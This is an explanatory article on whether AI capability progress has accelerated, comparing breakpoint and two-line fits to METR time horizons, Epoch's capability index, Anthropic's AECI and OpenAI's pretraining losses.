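METR measures a model's ability by its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do the software tasks that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Analysts plot the horizon's logarithm, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line. A 40% steeper slope shortens a doubling time of seven months to five.

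The usual calculation assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxes this assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and was close to a straight line elsewhere. Fithian's estimates also did better in cross-validation than those from the usual calculation. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models that improved steadily would therefore appear to speed up between 2 and 30 minutes and then slow down, so a breakpoint near either end of that range may come from measuring ability in human time.

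Errors in the human times matter less for the trend if they affect all tasks alike, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor shifts the line without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in those times, including failed attempts by people. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if stronger programmers were timed on the harder tasks, the longest horizons would be too short and the recent trend too flat. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

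### One kink or two lines

In December 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score had risen almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two before that. It found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It linked both to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and to a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

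The first date is early for that explanation, because the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. The date is also uncertain in the time-horizon data. An informal analysis used BIC to compare a straight line with one that has a breakpoint. The middle 90% of breakpoints in resampled data ran from the start of 2023 to about May 2024, which excludes Epoch's October date.

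A larger comparison followed in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning tasks. The candidates were:

- one straight line
- two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest
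- a segmented line, where BIC decided whether to include a breakpoint
- five curves that steepen gradually, ranging from a line with a small logarithmic term to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date

Epoch compared the curves by forecasting. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors on later models, then added one observation and repeated. The main criterion was the error over the next six months. This is a more demanding test than BIC because a spurious break that improves the fit to past data will usually make forecasts worse.

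The two separate lines forecast best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. Epoch also checked whether leaving out single observations or short stretches of data would change which fit forecast best. On each measure, several gradually steepening curves did nearly as well as the best one, so Epoch concluded it could not determine a precise growth rate.

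The good result for the two-line model does not quite support a break at an unknown date, because that model also separates reasoning models from the others, while the segmented fit uses only release dates. Someone forecasting in early 2024 could not have drawn the second line. The segmented fit also joins its two lines, so it cannot represent a jump in level.

On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts. Epoch suggests that this benchmark, which gives models five attempts and no outside tools, differs from the settings developers had trained for. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a general acceleration than agreement among three unrelated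 measures would be.

### How much depends on GPT-4

Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a trend of 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. The reasoning trend line was fitted to 13 record-holding models and the non-reasoning line to 10. On the day the first reasoning models appeared, their line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line.

These lines help explain why the December kink came so early. Extended backwards, they cross in February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model. A curve that cannot jump has to start rising early to reach the new level in time, so its breakpoint can come well before the event that caused the rise.

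The slower trend depends heavily on its first model, GPT-4 from March 2023, because the next record, Claude 3 Opus, came almost a year later. Starting the trend at Claude 3 Opus raises the slope for non-reasoning models from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year. The reasoning line is then only 1.3 times as steep as the non-reasoning line, compared with 2.2 times in Epoch's version. The jump barely changes, at 4.9 points.

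GPT-4's score is also uncertain. Epoch gives the March 2023 version 126.2 points but the June version 121.9. If the March version had scored 121.9, the slope would be 8.3 points a year.

The conclusion can change with the starting point when the curves from earlier sections are fitted to the overall ECI record. Eighteen models held the record in turn, from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The calculation uses least squares, assumes independent errors with equal variance, and counts a breakpoint's position as one parameter.

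| Curve | BIC above the best, from GPT-4 | BIC above the best, from Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30.1 | 6.5 |
| Quadratic | 21.8 | 6.0 |
| Continuous kink | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| Step, with the same slope on both sides | 5.6 | 0 |
| Step and change of slope | 0 | 2.4 |

If the series starts with GPT-4, BIC selects a jump of about 8 points in September 2024 and a rise in slope from 2.3 to 14.2 points a year. If it starts one model later, BIC selects a jump of 3.7 points and no change in slope. In the longer series, the kink is an acceleration that could have happened at any time between March 2023 and February 2024, but in the shorter one it is a slowdown in December 2024, from about 20 points a year to 14.

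The jump is therefore better established than the acceleration. Still, GPT-3.5, from March 2022, scored 118.6 points in Epoch's December data, which means the record rose by only about 5 points a year between then and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. So the slope probably did increase later, but the size of the increase depends on a few early models with uncertain scores.

### How soon an acceleration would show

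*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also used capability scores to look for future accelerations. In simulated data, the method reliably detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. The simulations used a single breakpoint, but the researchers note that real accelerations may be more gradual.

Two to three months is enough to notice a departure from the trend, but hardly enough to tell whether growth has sped up or the record has jumped once. Suppose the ECI trend doubled from 14 points a year to 28. The record would be 2.3 points above the old line after two months and 3.5 points above it after three. At the pace of the past two years, one or two new record-holders would have appeared by then. A single jump of three points would look the same. Telling the two apart would require more models, which would keep pulling away from the old line if growth had sped up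 but run parallel to it after a single jump.

### Anthropic's jump and METR's estimate

This problem arose with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to a limited group in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's score, examines whether the jump would last. Leaked information suggested the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If the jump came from using more compute than Anthropic's usual trend implied, later models might return to a slower pace. Anthropic's own ECI scores might also be too high if the company optimises more for its internal benchmarks.

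A high last point can also make the slope ratio depend heavily on where the break is placed. Suppose models appear at equal intervals and each gains 2 points, except the last, which gains 8. If the break is at the second-to-last model, the new slope is four times the old one. If the break is two models earlier, a line fitted to the last four models is only 1.9 times as steep as the old one. Anyone who reports such a ratio should therefore show how it changes when the break moves by one or two models.

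Anthropic's public models show the same sensitivity. In Epoch's September data, the scores of the company's record-setting models rose by 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to September 2025, and by 14 points a year from November 2025 to the end of May 2026. Including Claude Fable 5, which came out twelve days after the last of those models, raises the later rate to 18 points a year and the ratio of the later rate to the earlier one from 1.1 to 1.4.

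METR had access to much more evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and saw unreleased models and internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public evidence is mainly the trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

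| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The lower end of the range across analyses, 1.1, is well outside the confidence interval, so choices such as which models to include add uncertainty that the interval does not include.

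The comparison period matters too. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) gives the comparison period as the previous twelve months. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was working about twice as quickly as a year earlier. These comparisons would be equivalent only if progress had been steady throughout the earlier period.

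**A jump plus a smaller change in slope**

METR argued that a single jump isn't the whole explanation. After a pure jump, later models should improve at the old rate, which METR's ratio implies was about 15 AECI points a year, but the recent trend is about 29 points a year.

The pseudonymous writer dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replied that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the published points well. If the slope changes ten weeks after the first version of Mythos Preview instead, the ratio is 1.69. dprkay finds a delay plausible because researchers need time to make use of a new model. dprkay drew these lines through a published graph without a formal comparison, and acknowledges that the error bars are large enough for the pattern to be noise.

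The choice of models also changes the answer. When dprkay fitted a line without the Mythos models, it climbed about 35 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. At those rates the two lines would soon meet, so they can't both continue. One possible reason for the faster climb is that the smaller models were catching up by learning from Mythos. METR's graph also includes unreleased versions that appear to be earlier or later checkpoints of models already on it, so these points are not fully independent observations.

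The models released between October 2025 and the jump best distinguish the explanations. Suppose the old rate is 15 points a year. If the rate doubles in October, models should be 7.5 points above the old line after six months and 15 above it after a year. If the old rate instead continues for six months, then scores jump by 9 points and the slope becomes 1.63 times as steep, models should be on the old line until the jump and 13.7 points above it after a year. The two curves differ by 7.5 points just before the jump, but by no more than about 1.5 points in the six months after it, which is too little to detect with a few noisy scores.

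On Epoch's public index, the scores of those intermediate models suggest a jump. Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were between 0.6 and 3.0 points above an extension of Anthropic's trend from before October 2025. If the rate of progress had doubled in October, Opus 4.8 would have been about 8.6 points above that line. Claude Fable 5, released twelve days after Opus 4.8, was 6.0 points above it. This evidence is only suggestive, because METR used a different index and had later and unreleased models. But it fits dprkay's guess that progress was about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

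The difference matters in practice because a jump adds to a model's ability once, while a steeper slope adds to it every month. According to Cotra, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Soon after METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their expected date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

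### When the record changes hands

A record that combines several companies can have a breakpoint even if none of them accelerates. Suppose company A is at 130 points and gains 6 a year, while company B is at 126 and gains 14. When B overtakes A after six months, the slope of the record rises from 6 to 14 points a year. A segmented regression would correctly find this breakpoint, even though both companies progressed steadily.

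In a late 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist used company-level trends to reinterpret both reported accelerations. On this account, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, which let it lead the industry for a while. Anthropic's trend showed no break at that time, but its rate doubled once in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the industry did not speed up twice to four times its original pace.

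Epoch's data support the first part. OpenAI's best score rose by only 2.9 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then by 7.6 points five weeks later with o1-mini. Anthropic's models gained about 12 points a year on average from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first Anthropic model that Epoch counts as a reasoning model, was only about two points above the company's trend.

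Mixing companies may also explain why METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers. METR offered two other explanations: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

From this history, nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's late break might be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached OpenAI's models a year earlier. METR instead guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, although it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. A breakpoint cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict a steeper line from about the same date. Their predictions for later models differ more. A new training method could raise the rate once and leave another straight line, while AI that speeds up research could make the line steeper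 with each generation. Another year of data, plotted separately for each company, would therefore help more than a more precise date for the break.

### A break in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining losses for its models. Using them avoids mixing data from different companies, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's loss curve in response.

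Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models that OpenAI trained since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured their loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. A fit with two straight segments put the break in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and about 0.156 a year after it, or 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from about four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

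The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. If loss had been falling by 0.06 a year before the break, the same later slope would be only 2.6 times as steep. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear. METR thinks this may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before that, while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different data, so their values are not directly comparable.

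gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment by another pseudonymous writer, proposes that delayed improvements arrived together. OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If OpenAI then fixed its pretraining, applied the accumulated improvements and used computing power it already had, loss would fall quickly without any lasting change in the pace of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

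A backlog of unreleased improvements is numerically plausible. Suppose OpenAI's methods improved steadily by 0.06 a year, but for two years its models improved by only 0.022 a year, leaving a backlog of 0.076. Releasing that backlog over the nine months after February 2026, along with the normal improvement of 0.045, would lower the loss by 0.121. METR's steeper slope of 0.156 a year gives almost the same fall over nine months, 0.117. Once the backlog is used up, loss should again fall by about 0.06 a year. If it keeps falling by 0.156 a year instead, after six months it will be about 0.05 lower than the backlog explanation predicts. Models released in 2027 could therefore help distinguish between the explanations, provided that OpenAI keeps publishing losses on the same data.

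METR reports no matching break in the ECI or in its own METR Capability Index (MCI), which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) used in its evaluation of public models. Techkoll reports that in a December 5 note, three METR researchers suggested a reason for this, which is that models also differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens, for example to work through a problem before answering. The ECI and MCI let models use output flexibly, so scores can improve this way even when loss barely changes.

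Capability can also rise without a matching change in pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning produced much of that 22-point gain. A break in one measure therefore won't always appear in the other.

This makes METR's explanation possible but does not establish it. The ECI could stay straight while loss improved faster only if gains from using output tokens slowed at about the same time. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and says such notes receive less review than its reports.

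The absence of a break is also uncertain, because Epoch's September data contain only four record-holders from February 2026 onwards. Their scores rise by 18.6 points a year, with a standard error of about 4.5 if their scatter matches that of earlier reasoning models. This rules out a sevenfold increase, to about 100 points a year, but not a 50% increase. The two ratios also need not match, because loss and the ECI have different scales.

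A more direct test would run old and new models on the same benchmarks with a strict limit on output. If METR's explanation is right, their scores should follow the loss more closely, and the 2026 break should become visible as the limit tightens.
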